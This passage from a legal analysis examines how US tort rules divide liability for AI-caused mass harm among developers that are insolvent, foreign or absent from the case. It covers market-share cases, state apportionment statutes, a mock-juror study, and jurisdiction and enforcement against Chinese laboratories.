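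Three of those claims went to trial together in 2019, in litigation usually known as *Burton v. American Cyanamid*. Pigment makers were missing from the trial for different reasons. The trial judge had dismissed American Cyanamid for lack of jurisdiction, and National Lead, a leading producer in Milwaukee, had settled before trial. Armstrong Containers was a defendant only because it had succeeded to the business of an earlier pigment maker. The jury found Armstrong, DuPont and Sherwin-Williams liable and awarded each plaintiff $2 million.

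A second phase of the trial was supposed to divide the damages, but the three companies agreed on a division themselves. They assigned 12.5 percent of the fault to National Lead and accepted joint and several liability for the rest. On an award of $2 million, that left the three to cover $1.75 million, with no deduction for American Cyanamid. Experienced defense lawyers accepted these terms, but the agreement is not a precedent. No jury divided the damages under risk contribution in either *Thomas* or *Burton*.

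The Seventh Circuit then threw out the verdicts. In *Cesar Sifuentes v. Armstrong Containers Inc*, the same litigation under another plaintiff's name, Judge St. Eve (2021) held that the trial judge had applied *Thomas* too broadly. The *Thomas* rule covered companies that made the pigment, but the trial judge had also let the jury hold them liable for selling paint that contained other companies' pigment. This had extended DuPont's period of possible liability from seven years to nearly fifty. According to Foley & Lardner's *Seventh Circuit Confronts Wisconsin's "Risk-Contribution" Theory* (2021), one company won outright and the other two got a new trial.

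St. Eve compared the paint companies to a bookseller, who does not "market" paper. By the same logic, risk contribution would cover only the developers of the AI models that might have done the harm, not a company that builds an application on someone else's model. If those developers were abroad or bankrupt, victims could not use this theory to make the application company pay the developers' share, even though it was solvent and closest to the victims. They would have to sue it on other grounds, such as its own carelessness in deploying the model.

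### Reallocating what nobody can collect

When the model is known, the ordinary rules for multiple wrongdoers apply instead of risk contribution. In Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's classification, pure joint and several liability makes defendants bear the risk that one of them is insolvent and the burden of identifying wrongdoers whom the plaintiff did not sue. Pure several liability puts both burdens on the plaintiff, and intermediate rules often allocate them separately.

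The American Law Institute found the states so divided that its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Apportionment of Liability* (2000) does not recommend a single rule. It sets out five, which it calls tracks:

- Track A is joint and several liability.
- Track B is several liability.
- Track C is joint and several liability with reallocation of any share that proves uncollectible.
- Track D makes a defendant jointly and severally liable only if its percentage reaches a threshold.
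- Track E makes defendants jointly and severally liable for economic losses, such as repair bills and lost earnings, and severally liable for noneconomic losses, such as pain.

Track C resembles an older model law, the Uniform Comparative Fault Act of 1977. Under the Act, a party asks the court, normally within a year of the judgment, to find that another party's share is uncollectible. The court then divides that share among the remaining parties in proportion to their fault. The insolvent party still owes the money if it later becomes able to pay.

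When a court divides an insolvent defendant's share among the remaining parties, a victim who was partly to blame bears some of it. Suppose a business loses $100 to a worm after ignoring a security update, and the jury assigns 10 percent of the fault to the business, 50 percent to defendant A, 20 percent to defendant B and 20 percent to defendant C, which is bankrupt. The business must bear its own $10. The court divides C's $20 in the ratio 10 to 50 to 20, so the business absorbs another $2.50, A pays an extra $12.50 and B pays an extra $5. The business recovers $87.50 in total. It would recover $90 under pure joint and several liability and $70 under several liability.

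Reallocation costs blameless victims nothing, so a legislature that already favors joint and several liability would seem to lose nothing by adding it. The Future of Life Institute's model bill could borrow the clause almost unchanged to fill its gap on insolvent developers. The one-year limit would need reconsidering, though, because a developer facing billions of dollars in claims might take longer than that to become insolvent.

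The Act's reallocation clause covers insolvent parties but not nonparties. The jury assigns fault only to the parties and to anyone who has settled, so if C is a foreign company that nobody has brought into the case, it gets no percentage, and A and B divide the whole loss. The victims end up in the same position as if C were an insolvent party, but A and B have a stronger objection because no jury has determined C's share of the fault, as it would have for a bankrupt defendant.

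A reallocation clause can also have little effect. Minnesota's section 604.02 contains nearly the same clause as the Act, but it also makes most defendants only severally liable unless their fault exceeds 50 percent. In *Staab v. Diocese of St. Cloud*, a woman was hurt when her husband pushed her wheelchair over a drop at a church school. She sued only the diocese, and the jury assigned half the fault to the diocese and half to her husband. The Minnesota Supreme Court held in 2012 that the diocese owed only its half. In 2014, it held that reallocation could not make a severally liable defendant pay more than its own share. The clause now helps mainly when some defendant is already jointly and severally liable.

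Minnesota has a separate clause for products, which may matter more for AI. It reallocates an uncollectible share among the other companies in the chain of manufacture and distribution, but not to the victim. If courts treated a model as a product, the developer, the company that adapted it and the company that sold it could have to cover one another's uncollectible shares. *Staab* did not involve a product, so it did not settle how broadly this clause applies.

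### Fault thresholds and kinds of loss

Wisconsin's general statute sets a strict threshold for joint and several liability. Under section 895.045, in the Wisconsin Legislature's text as of August 2026, a defendant in a negligence case is jointly and severally liable only if its share of the causal negligence is at least 51 percent. Any other defendant owes only its own percentage, even when the victim is blameless. However, parties that carry out a common scheme are jointly and severally liable whatever their shares. Similar conduct alone does not amount to a common scheme, so AI developers would not become liable for one another just by racing to release similar models.

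In strict liability claims for defective products, Wisconsin calculates a defendant's percentage of responsibility in two steps. Suppose the jury attributes 75 percent of the responsibility for a $100 loss to a defect in an AI model and the rest to someone else's carelessness. It then finds the model's developer responsible for 60 percent of the defect and the company that fine-tuned the model responsible for 40 percent. The developer's share of the loss is 60 percent of 75 percent, or 45 percent, so it owes $45. If the fine-tuning company is bankrupt, the victims lose the $30 it owes. A moderately higher estimate of the defect's share can more than double the developer's liability. If the jury attributes 90 percent of the responsibility to the defect, the developer's share rises to 54 percent and it owes the whole $100.

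A threshold of this kind treats insolvent and absent wrongdoers alike, but assigning fault to an absent one can push a solvent defendant below it. Wisconsin courts have let juries assign fault to people who will never pay, such as an employer shielded by workers' compensation law. If a jury in a negligence case compares only A and B and puts A at 60 percent, A owes all the damages. If the jury also assigns 20 percent to an absent developer and keeps A and B in the same ratio, A falls to 48 percent, below the threshold, and owes only that share. The victims then lose the absent developer's share and their protection against B's insolvency.

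California's rule depends instead on the kind of loss. Under section 1431.2 of its Civil Code, which voters approved in 1986, defendants remain jointly and severally liable for economic damages but owe only their own percentages of noneconomic damages. If $70 of a $100 loss is economic, and A, B and C are again responsible for 50, 30 and 20 percent, C's absence or bankruptcy costs the victims 20 percent of the other $30, or $6. A worm that only damaged computers and interrupted business would cause almost entirely economic loss, so the solvent developers would have to cover nearly all of the loss. In a market-share case, *Brown* would apply instead.

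Under section 1601 of New York's Civil Practice Law and Rules, a defendant whose share is 50 percent or less generally owes only that share of the noneconomic loss in a personal injury case. The section doesn't cover property damage, which is still subject to joint and several liability. If the victims prove that they could not, with due diligence, obtain jurisdiction over a nonparty, the court ignores that nonparty's fault when it calculates the shares, but it still counts a bankrupt defendant's fault. In the $100 example, the victims lose $6 if C is a bankrupt defendant and nothing if C is outside the court's jurisdiction.

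| Rule | Who covers an insolvent defendant's share | Who covers an unreachable nonparty's share |
|---|---|---|
| *Collins*, one defendant | Not applicable: if the only defendant is insolvent, the victim loses everything | That defendant |
| *Collins*, several defendants | Unsettled; the victim, on a literal reading | The defendants in court |
| Wisconsin section 895.046 | The victim | Unclear up to 20 percent of sales; above that, the claim fails |
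| Uniform Comparative Fault Act | The other parties, including a victim at fault | The parties in court, because the jury assigns the nonparty nothing |
| Wisconsin section 895.045 | A defendant at 51 percent or more; otherwise the victim | The same, though counting the nonparty may bring a defendant below 51 percent |
| California section 1431.2 | The other defendants for economic loss; the victim for noneconomic loss | The same |
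| New York section 1601 | The other defendants, except for noneconomic loss when each is at 50 percent or less | The other defendants, if the victim proves that jurisdiction was unobtainable |

Under the New York rule, victims can recover less if the court has jurisdiction over a foreign developer that keeps all its assets abroad than if it has none. When the court has jurisdiction, the developer's fault counts, which reduces the other defendants' shares of the noneconomic loss. The victims may then hold a judgment for the developer's share that they cannot collect.

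## Counting absent developers and proving their shares

Someone has to establish how large a missing developer's share of the liability is before victims can lose that share or others can cover it. The evidence is often poor, because the missing developer may be the one that holds it. If the share can't be proved, the loss usually falls on whoever had to prove it.

### Equal shares until a maker proves its own

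Three defendants were absent in *Martin v. Abbott Laboratories*, the DES case in which the Supreme Court of Washington rejected *Sindell* for distorting shares. One of these DES makers had never received the court papers, and the other two had received them but never appeared. Many DES makers apparently had no usable sales records. The court reasoned that a plaintiff should know what kind of pill her mother took, but that the makers were better placed to know when and where they had sold theirs. It therefore made the defendants prove the shares.

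A plaintiff in Washington can sue a single maker. The defendants that cannot clear themselves make up the market, and the court starts by presuming that their shares are equal. Any of them can replace its presumed share with its real one by showing that the figure is more likely right than wrong (a preponderance of the evidence). The court then adjusts the presumed shares of the others so that the total is 100 percent.

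Suppose the damages are $100,000 and only companies X and Y remain in the case. If neither proves its market share, each owes $50,000. If X proves that it had 20 percent of the market and Y proves nothing, X owes $20,000 and Y owes $80,000. If Y then proves that it had 60 percent, it owes $60,000, and the plaintiff loses the remaining $20,000, which other makers should have paid. The absent makers' share therefore falls on any defendant whose records are too poor to prove its own share, or on the plaintiff if every defendant proves its share.

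This can be harsh on a small company. If a fire destroyed Y's ledgers, Y could owe 80 percent of the damages despite having sold only 5 percent of the DES. The court allowed Y to reduce its presumed share by bringing other makers into the case, but did not say what should happen if those makers no longer existed.

### Makers A to E

In *George v. Parke-Davis* (1987), the Washington Supreme Court considered seven questions from a federal court about how to apply *Martin* to a DES claim. The fifth was whether to count makers that were bankrupt, defunct or otherwise unavailable.

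George wanted the court to adopt joint and several liability instead. She pointed out that if the only two defendants each proved a 30 percent share, a plaintiff would lose 40 percent of her damages. The court refused. Bankruptcy does not change how much DES a company sold, so a bankrupt maker's share counts if someone proves it. The plaintiff then loses that money, as she would in any other case where the wrongdoer cannot pay.

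The court treated presumed shares differently. A defendant without records could bring in many defunct companies, each of which would take an equal share and pay nothing. The court thought this "neither fair nor equitable". It held that a defendant that brings in a company not amenable to suit, which in this opinion includes bankrupt and defunct companies, must prove that company's actual market share. If the defendant cannot, the company is assigned no share.

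The court illustrated the rule with a plaintiff who has $100,000 in damages and sues makers A and B. B then brings in C, D and E.

| Maker | Situation | Share | Owes | Plaintiff collects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Can pay; proved its share | 20% | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| B | Can pay; share unproved | 35% | $35,000 | $35,000 |
| C | Can pay; share unproved | 35% | $35,000 | $35,000 |
| D | Not amenable to suit; share proved | 10% | $10,000 | $0 |
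| E | Not amenable to suit; share unproved | None | $0 | $0 |
| Total | | 100% | $100,000 | $90,000 |

A owes 20 percent whatever happens to the others. D's proved 10 percent also counts, but the plaintiff bears that part of the loss. B and C have proved nothing, so they split the remaining 70 percent equally and owe 35 percent each. E is not counted because it cannot be made to pay and nobody knows how much it sold.

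B still benefits from bringing in the others. With only A and B in the case, B would have owed $80,000. Adding C cuts that to $40,000, and proving D's share cuts it to $35,000. If E had also received a presumed share, B, C and E would each have taken a third of the 70 percent, and the plaintiff would have collected only $66,667.

The protection lasts only while at least one solvent defendant cannot prove its share. If B and C each proved a 15 percent share, the plaintiff would collect $50,000. She would then bear E's share of the loss, even though nobody had proved E's sales.

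A settlement can also leave part of the damages unpaid. Suppose three makers have equal presumed shares of $100,000 in damages and one settles for $20,000. Under *George*, the other two still owe $33,333 each, so the plaintiff ends up $13,333 short. AI victims in Washington who accepted a small payment from a struggling developer could not make the remaining developers cover the difference.

### Putting an absent company on the verdict form

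When the court knows which model caused the harm, a jury assigns percentages of fault instead of market shares, and states differ on whether the jury can assign a percentage to a nonparty.

Florida lets a jury assign a percentage of fault to a developer that is not a party to the suit. Under section 768.81 of the state's statutes, *Comparative fault* (Florida Senate, 2026), a defendant must give notice in its pleadings that it blames a nonparty, and must name the nonparty if it can or otherwise describe it as specifically as practicable. At trial, the defendant must prove by a preponderance of the evidence that the nonparty was at fault in causing the injury. Liability in Florida is several, so the victims lose whatever share the jury assigns to a company they cannot reach. The section does not cover actions "based upon an intentional tort", and victims of a deliberate attack could argue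 that this exclusion applies to their suit against a careless developer.

Texas makes it easier for a defendant to raise the issue. Under chapter 33 of the state's *Civil Practice and Remedies Code*, a defendant can ask to designate a "responsible third party" no later than 60 days before trial, and the definition does not require that person to be solvent or within the court's jurisdiction. The judge must agree unless another party objects and shows that the defendant has not alleged enough facts. After the parties have had time to gather evidence, the plaintiff can ask the judge to strike the designation, and the defendant must then produce enough evidence to create a genuine dispute about the third party's responsibility.

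A Texas defendant can try to shift blame to an unknown person, designated as "John Doe", if that person's act was probably criminal. The Court of Civil Appeals of Texas treated an illegal left turn as sufficient in *In re Windstar Trucking, LLC* (2022). Using a model to launch a worm would clearly qualify, but only removing a model's safeguards and posting the result might not be a crime. If it weren't, a developer could not use this provision to shift blame to the person who did it.

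As in Wisconsin, a designation can also lower a defendant's share of fault enough to avoid joint and several liability, which in Texas applies above 50 percent. If an American developer and an absent Chinese laboratory are the only ones at fault for a $20 billion loss, reducing the American company's share from 51 percent to 50 halves what it owes. The company would therefore have good reason to spend heavily on proving that the laboratory's share was one percentage point higher.

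Lawyers call this tactic blaming the empty chair. The absent company has no lawyer to explain its decisions or cross-examine the defendant's experts, so that job falls to the plaintiffs. Victims of an AI catastrophe could have to argue that a laboratory they had wanted to sue behaved fairly responsibly. They would have to do this without the laboratory's documents, though the defendant would usually lack them too. In Texas, a finding against the absent party cannot be used to impose liability on it in another case, so the victims could not rely on the jury's percentage in a Chinese court.

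Defendants already try to shift fault to absent manufacturers in cases about imported goods. In New Hampshire, juries can assign fault to nonparties under the state supreme court's decision in *DeBenedetto v. CLD Consulting Engineers, Inc* (2006). A distributor relied on that decision in *Virgin v. Fireworks of Tilton* (2019), a case about injuries from fireworks, and named a Chinese company as the manufacturer. But the claim was for breach of warranty, and the New Hampshire Supreme Court held that the apportionment statute covers only tort actions, according to the American Inns of Court's *The Turbulent Teen Years of Apportionment in Civil Cases*. A business that bought access to a model might use a warranty claim to prevent a jury from assigning fault to an absent developer, but most victims of a worm would have bought nothing from its developer.

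Oregon does not allow juries to count a developer beyond the court's reach unless it has settled. Under the Oregon Legislature's *ORS 31.600 Contributory negligence not bar to recovery*, juries compare the fault of the parties and of anyone who has settled. They may not consider the fault of anyone else who is outside the court's jurisdiction, is immune, or can no longer be sued because the time limit has passed. A 2007 bill would have let juries consider people outside the jurisdiction, but the current statute still forbids it. A defendant can still argue that the absent company was solely to blame, but this is risky. If the jury finds the defendant even slightly at fault, it must reject that defense and cannot assign the absent company a share of the fault.

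In the earlier $100 example, A is 50 percent responsible, B 30 percent and C 20 percent. If C is a foreign developer beyond the court's jurisdiction, how much the victims recover depends heavily on the state.

| State | A bears | B bears | Victims lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | $50.00 | $30.00 | $20.00 |
| Texas | $50.00 | $30.00 | $20.00 |
| New Hampshire | $70.00, if B contributes its share | $30.00 | $0 |
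| Oregon | $62.50 | $37.50 | $0 |

The first three rows assume that the defendants can prove C's fault. The Oregon row assumes that jurors keep A and B in the same ratio when they leave C out. New Hampshire's result differs from Texas's because a defendant in New Hampshire becomes jointly and severally liable at 50 percent instead of above it, as the Massachusetts Bar Association's *New England states differ in approaches to damage allocations* explains. Massachusetts juries, like Oregon's, cannot assign damages to absent wrongdoers, and each defendant in Massachusetts is liable for everything the victim has not already recovered.

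New Hampshire's rule also shows that the law can count an absent company without making the victims bear its share. A legislature could let the jury measure an absent developer's fault and then reallocate that percentage among the developers that can pay. This would answer the complaint that A and B are covering a share nobody has measured, although the jury would still be measuring it in a one-sided trial.

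In product cases, subsection 10 of the New York Legislature's *N.Y. Civil Practice Law & Rules Section 1602* can remove the usual cap on a defendant's liability if the manufacturer is not a party. The victim must prove that no diligent effort could have brought the manufacturer under the court's jurisdiction, and that the manufacturer would have been liable if it had been there. The defendant may then "be charged with joint liability" for the manufacturer's share, according to one decision from the New York Courts. If courts treated an AI model as a product, an American company selling an application built on a Chinese model could owe the Chinese laboratory's share as well as its own, but the victims would have to prove what the laboratory did wrong.

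### Colorado's rule for developers and deployers

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), signed in May, replaces the state's earlier AI Act and requires courts to divide fault between developers of automated technology and the deployers that used it, according to their relative fault. The rule applies when someone sues under the state's antidiscrimination laws because the technology materially influenced an important decision about them, such as whether to hire them. The law does not create joint and several liability, but it leaves in place any that already exists.

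Under the act, a developer is liable only if the deployer used its product in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed, configured or agreed to by contract. Suppose an employer rejects applicants using a foreign open-weight model that was never meant for hiring. The absent developer has no share of the liability, and the employer cannot reduce its own share by blaming the developer. If the developer had advertised the model for hiring, it could have a large share. The act does not say whether a court can assign fault to a developer that is not a party, or who pays if the developer cannot be reached.

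The act applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027, though that date could slip. The law firm Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026) notes that the attorney general must first finish writing rules, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) says a pending lawsuit by x.AI could delay it. The fault rule and the limit on developers' liability cover only discrimination claims, so neither would apply to a worm or another physical or financial catastrophe.

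### Where jurors put a machine's share of the blame

All these rules assume that jurors can divide fault sensibly when someone who contributed to the harm is unavailable to bear a share. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a related problem with 199 American mock jurors recruited online. Each read two of four stories about harm involving generative AI: a fake kidnapping scam, a dangerous weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. The jurors first divided fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI system itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide it again among the other three.

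Thirty-six percent of the jurors had blamed the AI system in at least one story. When they could no longer blame it, they often moved some of that blame to someone other than the deployer. One juror who read about the leaked manuscript had assigned 10 percent to the victim, 40 to the deployer, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. In the second round, the same juror assigned 25 percent to the victim, 45 to the user and only 30 to the deployer, even though the AI was the deployer's product.

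In 71 of the 97 responses that had blamed the AI (73 percent), the victim or user gained blame and the deployer did not take on all of the AI's share. That figure rests on the assumption that the deployer is responsible for everything its AI did, which is a position about who ought to pay. The victim and user also gain blame if jurors merely scale up everyone's percentage in proportion. Measured against that benchmark, blame moved to the victim or user in 27 percent of responses. The lower figure is better evidence that jurors changed their view of who was at fault.

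Nguyen and colleagues argue that deployers and users who fail to take reasonable care should be jointly and severally liable for indivisible harm. Users usually have less money than deployers, so the victim may be unable to collect damages when blame moves to the user. Joint and several liability would let the victim collect those damages from the deployer if it was also at fault. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that this would not help where blame moved only to the victim, as it did in 23 of the 97 responses, and that the rule could burden smaller AI companies. They point out that Nevada and Oregon already make exceptions to several liability for some kinds of pollution, and that the European Union's new product liability rules allow joint and several liability for companies responsible for the same damage.

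Jurors who learn about the rule might find a rich company 1 percent at fault just so that the victim gets paid. To test this, the researchers ran a third round in which they explained a liability rule to each juror and showed what the percentages would mean in dollars. Few jurors crossed a threshold that changed who paid: 10 of 258 responses from those who had learned about such a threshold, against 3 of 131 in the comparison group. One juror raised a deployer's fault from 10 percent to exactly 51, the minimum for joint and several liability, because of an assumption that was not in the story. Across all the rules, findings that favored the victim rose by an average of 3.9 percentage points, with an uncertainty range from almost nothing to 7.6. These results are mildly reassuring, but a jury facing thousands of ruined victims and one solvent company would feel more pressure than someone filling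 in a survey.

The experiment did not test absent developers. The parties were a victim, a deployer, a user and a machine, and the jurors heard nothing about anyone's ability to pay. Nguyen and colleagues also left out the developer as a separate party, reasoning that it could settle its share with the deployer by contract. That is reasonable when a company buys access to a model from an American developer, but not when it downloads one from a laboratory it has never dealt with. The results still raise a doubt about Oregon's approach. When an absent party is left off the verdict form, some jurors may give part of its blame to the victim, who then loses that money under a rule meant to prevent the loss. Lawyers tend to assume instead that the remaining parties' shares will rise in proportion.

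### What records could prove a laboratory's share

A court that did allow evidence about an absent developer would have to decide what to measure, and *George* offers some guidance for cases in which several models could have caused the harm. The Washington Supreme Court wanted the narrowest market the evidence would support, which in George's case was a single pharmacy in Idaho. If no reliable local figures existed, the trial judge could admit county, state or national figures that gave a good approximation. The court also preferred to count pills of the strength the mother had taken, because total weight or revenue would include DES that could not have caused the injury. It allowed weight or revenue if the pill counts were missing and the figures were reliable enough.

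For a worm, the pharmacy would correspond to the models that were available when the attacker wrote it and could have done the job, and the right strength of pill to requests to write that kind of code. Revenue would be a poor substitute for counting those requests, since a laboratory that gives its model away may earn little from a version that millions of people use.

Download counts are probably the easiest evidence to obtain for an open-weight model, because the website that distributes it may publish them, but they are a poor measure of use. A single download may never be used or may serve a whole company. Automated systems can download the same files repeatedly, and copies that people share directly are never counted.

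Cloud companies' billing records are better evidence. Many people run open-weight models through these companies, and the records show how much each model was used. If the cloud company is American, a court could order it to produce them even if the laboratory that made the model ignored the case. The laboratory's own service would have logs too, but they might be in China, beyond the court's reach.

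None of this captures self-hosted use, in which people run a downloaded model on their own machines. Suppose the worm could have come from a closed American model, an open-weight American model or an open-weight Chinese one. The closed model received 40 million recorded relevant requests, and each of the others received 20 million through hosting companies. The closed developer appears to have half the market, but its true share is a quarter if people also made 40 million unrecorded requests to private copies of each open model.

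The error is likely to be worse for criminal use. A person planning an attack has good reason to avoid any service that keeps logs, so private copies may account for a much larger share of criminal use than of ordinary use. Even a perfect count of all requests could therefore understate the open models' share of the danger. Tests of how readily each model helps with an attack could correct for some of this, but not for how many attackers chose private copies.

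A closed developer's logs are more useful for clearing it than for proving its share. It can clear itself with only its own records, if they are complete and contain no request that could have produced the worm, but proving its share also requires the total for the whole market, including the part nobody can see. Courts accept indirect evidence for clearing a defendant. In *Martin*, Squibb left the case partly because the mother had paid $2.25 for her pills, less than Squibb's wholesale price of $3.20 for the same quantity.

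When someone has modified a released model, the court will often know which altered version did the harm but not how much the alteration contributed. Experts could give the same dangerous requests to the original model and the altered one. If the original refused nearly all of them and the altered version complied, that would support assigning a large share to the modifier. If the original complied almost as often, most of the responsibility would stay with the releaser. The jury could make this comparison without knowing the modifier's name. But the test requires a copy of the altered model, so it would be impossible if an attacker had altered the model privately and then deleted it.

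A court might also have to decide whether use of altered copies of a model counts toward the share of the developer that released it. *George* suggests it should not. Eli Lilly had allegedly supplied raw DES to another company, which made it into tablets, and the court refused to hold Lilly liable for those tablets. One reason was that plaintiffs could otherwise sue defunct tablet makers just to collect from their solvent suppliers. Another was that federal law made the tablet maker responsible for warning about the drug. The analogy is incomplete because no comparable federal rule makes someone who alters an AI model responsible for its safety.

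Because self-hosted use is hard to measure, the burden of proof could decide who pays for most of the harm from it. In Washington, solvent developers would have to cover that harm unless they could clear themselves or prove their shares, and an American company that releases its own weights would be especially exposed. In Florida, a developer that could not prove an absent laboratory's fault would get no reduction for it. In California, the burden would fall on the victims, because *Sindell* requires them to sue developers that together represent a substantial share of the market.

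## Collecting from Chinese and other foreign developers

Suppose a jury finds a Chinese laboratory responsible for 20 percent of a $20 billion loss. To collect the $4 billion, the victims need a court with power over the laboratory, valid delivery of their claim, a judgment, and assets they can seize. If they lack any of these, the $4 billion becomes a missing share. Moonshot, the Beijing company behind Kimi, is a useful example because Americans can buy access to its models through its own interface, download the weights it publishes, or use the services of other companies that run those weights.

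### Contact with a single state

Personal jurisdiction is a court's power to bind a particular defendant. Courts in a company's home state or country can hear any claim against it. Courts in another state can hear a claim only if the company deliberately dealt with that state and the claim arises from or relates to those dealings. The Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of due process sets these limits, which apply to ordinary tort suits in both state and federal courts. Besides affecting collection, the limits help determine in some states, such as Oregon, whether a jury can count the company's fault.

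In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three that Robert Nicastro could not sue a British manufacturer in New Jersey, where its metal-shearing machine had severed four of his fingers. The manufacturer had sold machines through an independent distributor in Ohio and attended trade shows in other states, but at most four of its machines had reached New Jersey. Four justices reasoned that a company that aims at the United States as a whole has not aimed at New Jersey. Justices Breyer and Alito agreed with the result only because a single sale was too little. Breyer did not want to announce a broad rule without considering companies that sell to the whole world from a website.

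Ten years later, in *Ford v. Montana*, the Court made it easier to sue a company in a state whose market it regularly serves. The case concerned two crashes, one in Montana and one in Minnesota, involving cars that Ford had first sold in other states. Ford argued that its business in Montana and Minnesota had therefore not caused the injuries. The justices unanimously held that Ford could be sued in both states anyway, because it had advertised, sold and serviced the same models there for years. They expressly declined to consider internet transactions.

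A paid interface gives victims their best argument for jurisdiction. If a laboratory regularly charges customers in Ohio, it serves the Ohio market much as Ford served Montana's. The Seventh Circuit went further in *NBA Properties v. HANWJH* (2022), holding that a Chinese online shop could be sued in Illinois for counterfeiting after selling one pair of basketball shorts there. But in March 2026 the same court declined to find jurisdiction in another suit against online sellers, according to the law firm Vedder, so a handful of sales may not be enough.

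Even steady sales might not be enough if the attacker used a downloaded copy of Kimi. In *Ford*, the cars themselves had crashed in the two states. Here, the worm would have reached victims in Ohio, but the model that wrote it might have run on a computer in another country. A court would have to decide whether a claim about the downloaded copy "relates to" Ohio subscriptions to the same model.

A download page is a weaker contact, because it is open to everyone and the laboratory may not know who uses it. In the view of the four justices in *Nicastro*, a laboratory does not target any state by posting such a page. The Ninth Circuit was more receptive to this kind of claim in *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025), where it let a Californian sue Shopify in California for installing tracking software on his phone, although Shopify treated customers in every state alike. But he alleged that Shopify knew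 where his phone was, and a laboratory that posts a file usually would not know where the people downloading it are.

Weights that other companies host are probably the weakest contact of all. McIntyre had a business relationship with its Ohio distributor, whereas an American cloud company may be able to host Kimi under a public license without dealing with Moonshot. The victims would have a stronger argument if Moonshot took a share of the host's revenue or helped the host find customers.

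### Jurisdiction based on a national market

The DES cases raised the same problem, because *Hymowitz* made each maker liable in proportion to its share of the national market, even if it had sold nothing in New York. In 1992, Jack Weinstein, a federal trial judge in Brooklyn, ruled in *In re DES Cases* that New York could exercise jurisdiction over such a maker. He thought it enough that the company had taken part in a national market whose effects reached New York. Under his test, if the state had an appreciable interest in the dispute, a company could avoid jurisdiction only by showing that defending itself there would cause it substantial hardship.

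The law-review note *Market-Share Liability After Hymowitz and Conley* takes the opposite view, arguing that the rules of personal jurisdiction should significantly restrain courts from applying the most expansive versions of market-share liability. *Nicastro* has since strengthened that position. If selling machines across the country did not subject McIntyre to suit in New Jersey, a share of the national market is a doubtful basis for suing a company that sold nothing in the state. A New York court might therefore adopt the *Hymowitz* rule for AI but lack jurisdiction over some of the developers whose shares it calculated.

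A federal claim would remove much of this difficulty. Under Rule 4(k)(2) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a federal court can count a foreign defendant's contacts with the whole country if no state's courts have jurisdiction over that defendant. The rule applies only to claims under federal law, so it doesn't cover ordinary tort claims, which arise under state law.

Congress may be able to go further still. A 2019 statute treats two Palestinian organizations as consenting to jurisdiction if they make certain payments connected with attacks on Americans or carry on certain activities in the United States. The Supreme Court upheld it in *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* (2025), a case brought by Americans injured in terrorist attacks abroad and relatives of those killed. The Court held that the Fifth Amendment, which applies to the federal government, limits jurisdiction less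 strictly than the Fourteenth, which applies to the states. However, the statute concerned terrorism and foreign policy, and the Court did not say how far Congress's power extends. Congress has not passed a similar law for foreign developers whose models cause mass harm in the United States, but after *Fuld* there would be a respectable argument that such a law was constitutional.

### Delivering the claim in China

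The victims must also serve the laboratory, which means formally delivering the claim to it. China and the United States both belong to the Hague Service Convention, a treaty on delivering court papers abroad. An American plaintiff normally sends translated papers to China's Ministry of Justice, which arranges delivery through the Chinese courts. China has objected to service by mail.

Many American plaintiffs used to avoid the delay by asking a judge to allow service by email. Two appeals courts have now rejected email service on defendants in mainland China. The first ruling, *Smart Study*, from December 2025, covers defendants with known physical addresses, according to Morrison Foerster's *Second Circuit Holds That the Hague Service Convention Prohibits Email Service* (2026). Transnational Litigation Blog's *Second Circuit Holds Hague Service Convention Prohibits Email Service on Chinese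 Defendants* reports that Judge Sullivan acknowledged the difficulties this creates for plaintiffs but wrote that the treaty was not designed to make service in China as fast as service in the United States.

The Seventh Circuit followed in *Kangol* on May 29, 2026, holding that the treaty did not allow service by email. Kangol, a clothing company, had sued 25 online sellers over alleged counterfeits. One of them, Hangzhou Silk, received the claim by email and began negotiating but did not appear in court. According to *Seventh Circuit Limits Email Service to Chinese SAD Scheme Defendants* on Eric Goldman's blog, Kangol won a default judgment, which a court can enter when a defendant does not respond, and collected the money from the seller's Amazon account. Hangzhou Silk contested the judgment only after Kangol had collected.

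The ruling has put other judgments at risk. Cross-Border Counselor LLP's *Chinese E-Commerce Sellers File Class Action* (2026) announces a suit to void thousands of default judgments that followed email service. The announcement comes from the sellers' lawyers, and the claim may fail. Still, victims of a catastrophe would be unwise to rely on email service when seeking a $4 billion judgment. The treaty does not apply when the defendant's address is unknown, but that exception would not cover a laboratory with a known office in Beijing.

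Service through the treaty can take many months. Article 15 lets an American judge enter a default judgment without proof of delivery if the victims have sent the papers properly, tried to obtain that proof and waited at least six months. China can also refuse a request that it considers a threat to its sovereignty or security. Letters Blogatory's *Case of the Day* reports that it refused one from Missouri in the COVID-19 litigation. The victims can avoid the treaty if the laboratory has an American subsidiary that state law treats as its agent for service. The Supreme Court allowed this in *Volkswagenwerk v. Schlunk* (1988) because the whole delivery happens inside the United States.

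### Finding assets to seize

A valid judgment lets the victims seize the laboratory's property in the United States, such as bank accounts and money that American customers owe it. A laboratory that sells a popular interface may have some of both, though probably far less than $4 billion, and one that only releases its model weights for free may have neither.

The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act shields foreign states and their agencies from most American lawsuits, which could protect a laboratory owned by the Chinese state. A company usually counts as an agency only if the state directly owns a majority of its shares, so a minority stake held by a government fund does not make it immune. Even a state-owned laboratory can lose its immunity when the claim is based on commercial activity with a sufficient connection to the United States. Selling access to a model would be commercial activity,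 but it is less clear whether publishing a model's weights for free would be.

Most of a Chinese laboratory's assets are likely to be in China, where the victims would need a Chinese court to enforce the American judgment. No treaty between the two countries requires this, but Chinese law permits enforcement based on reciprocity. In 2017, a court in Wuhan enforced a Los Angeles default judgment worth less than $150,000, partly because a federal court in California had earlier enforced a Chinese judgment. The Wuhan decision is usually described as the first by a Chinese court to enforce an American money judgment. A Shanghai court enforced another in 2018, and China's Supreme People's Court relaxed the reciprocity test in 2022.

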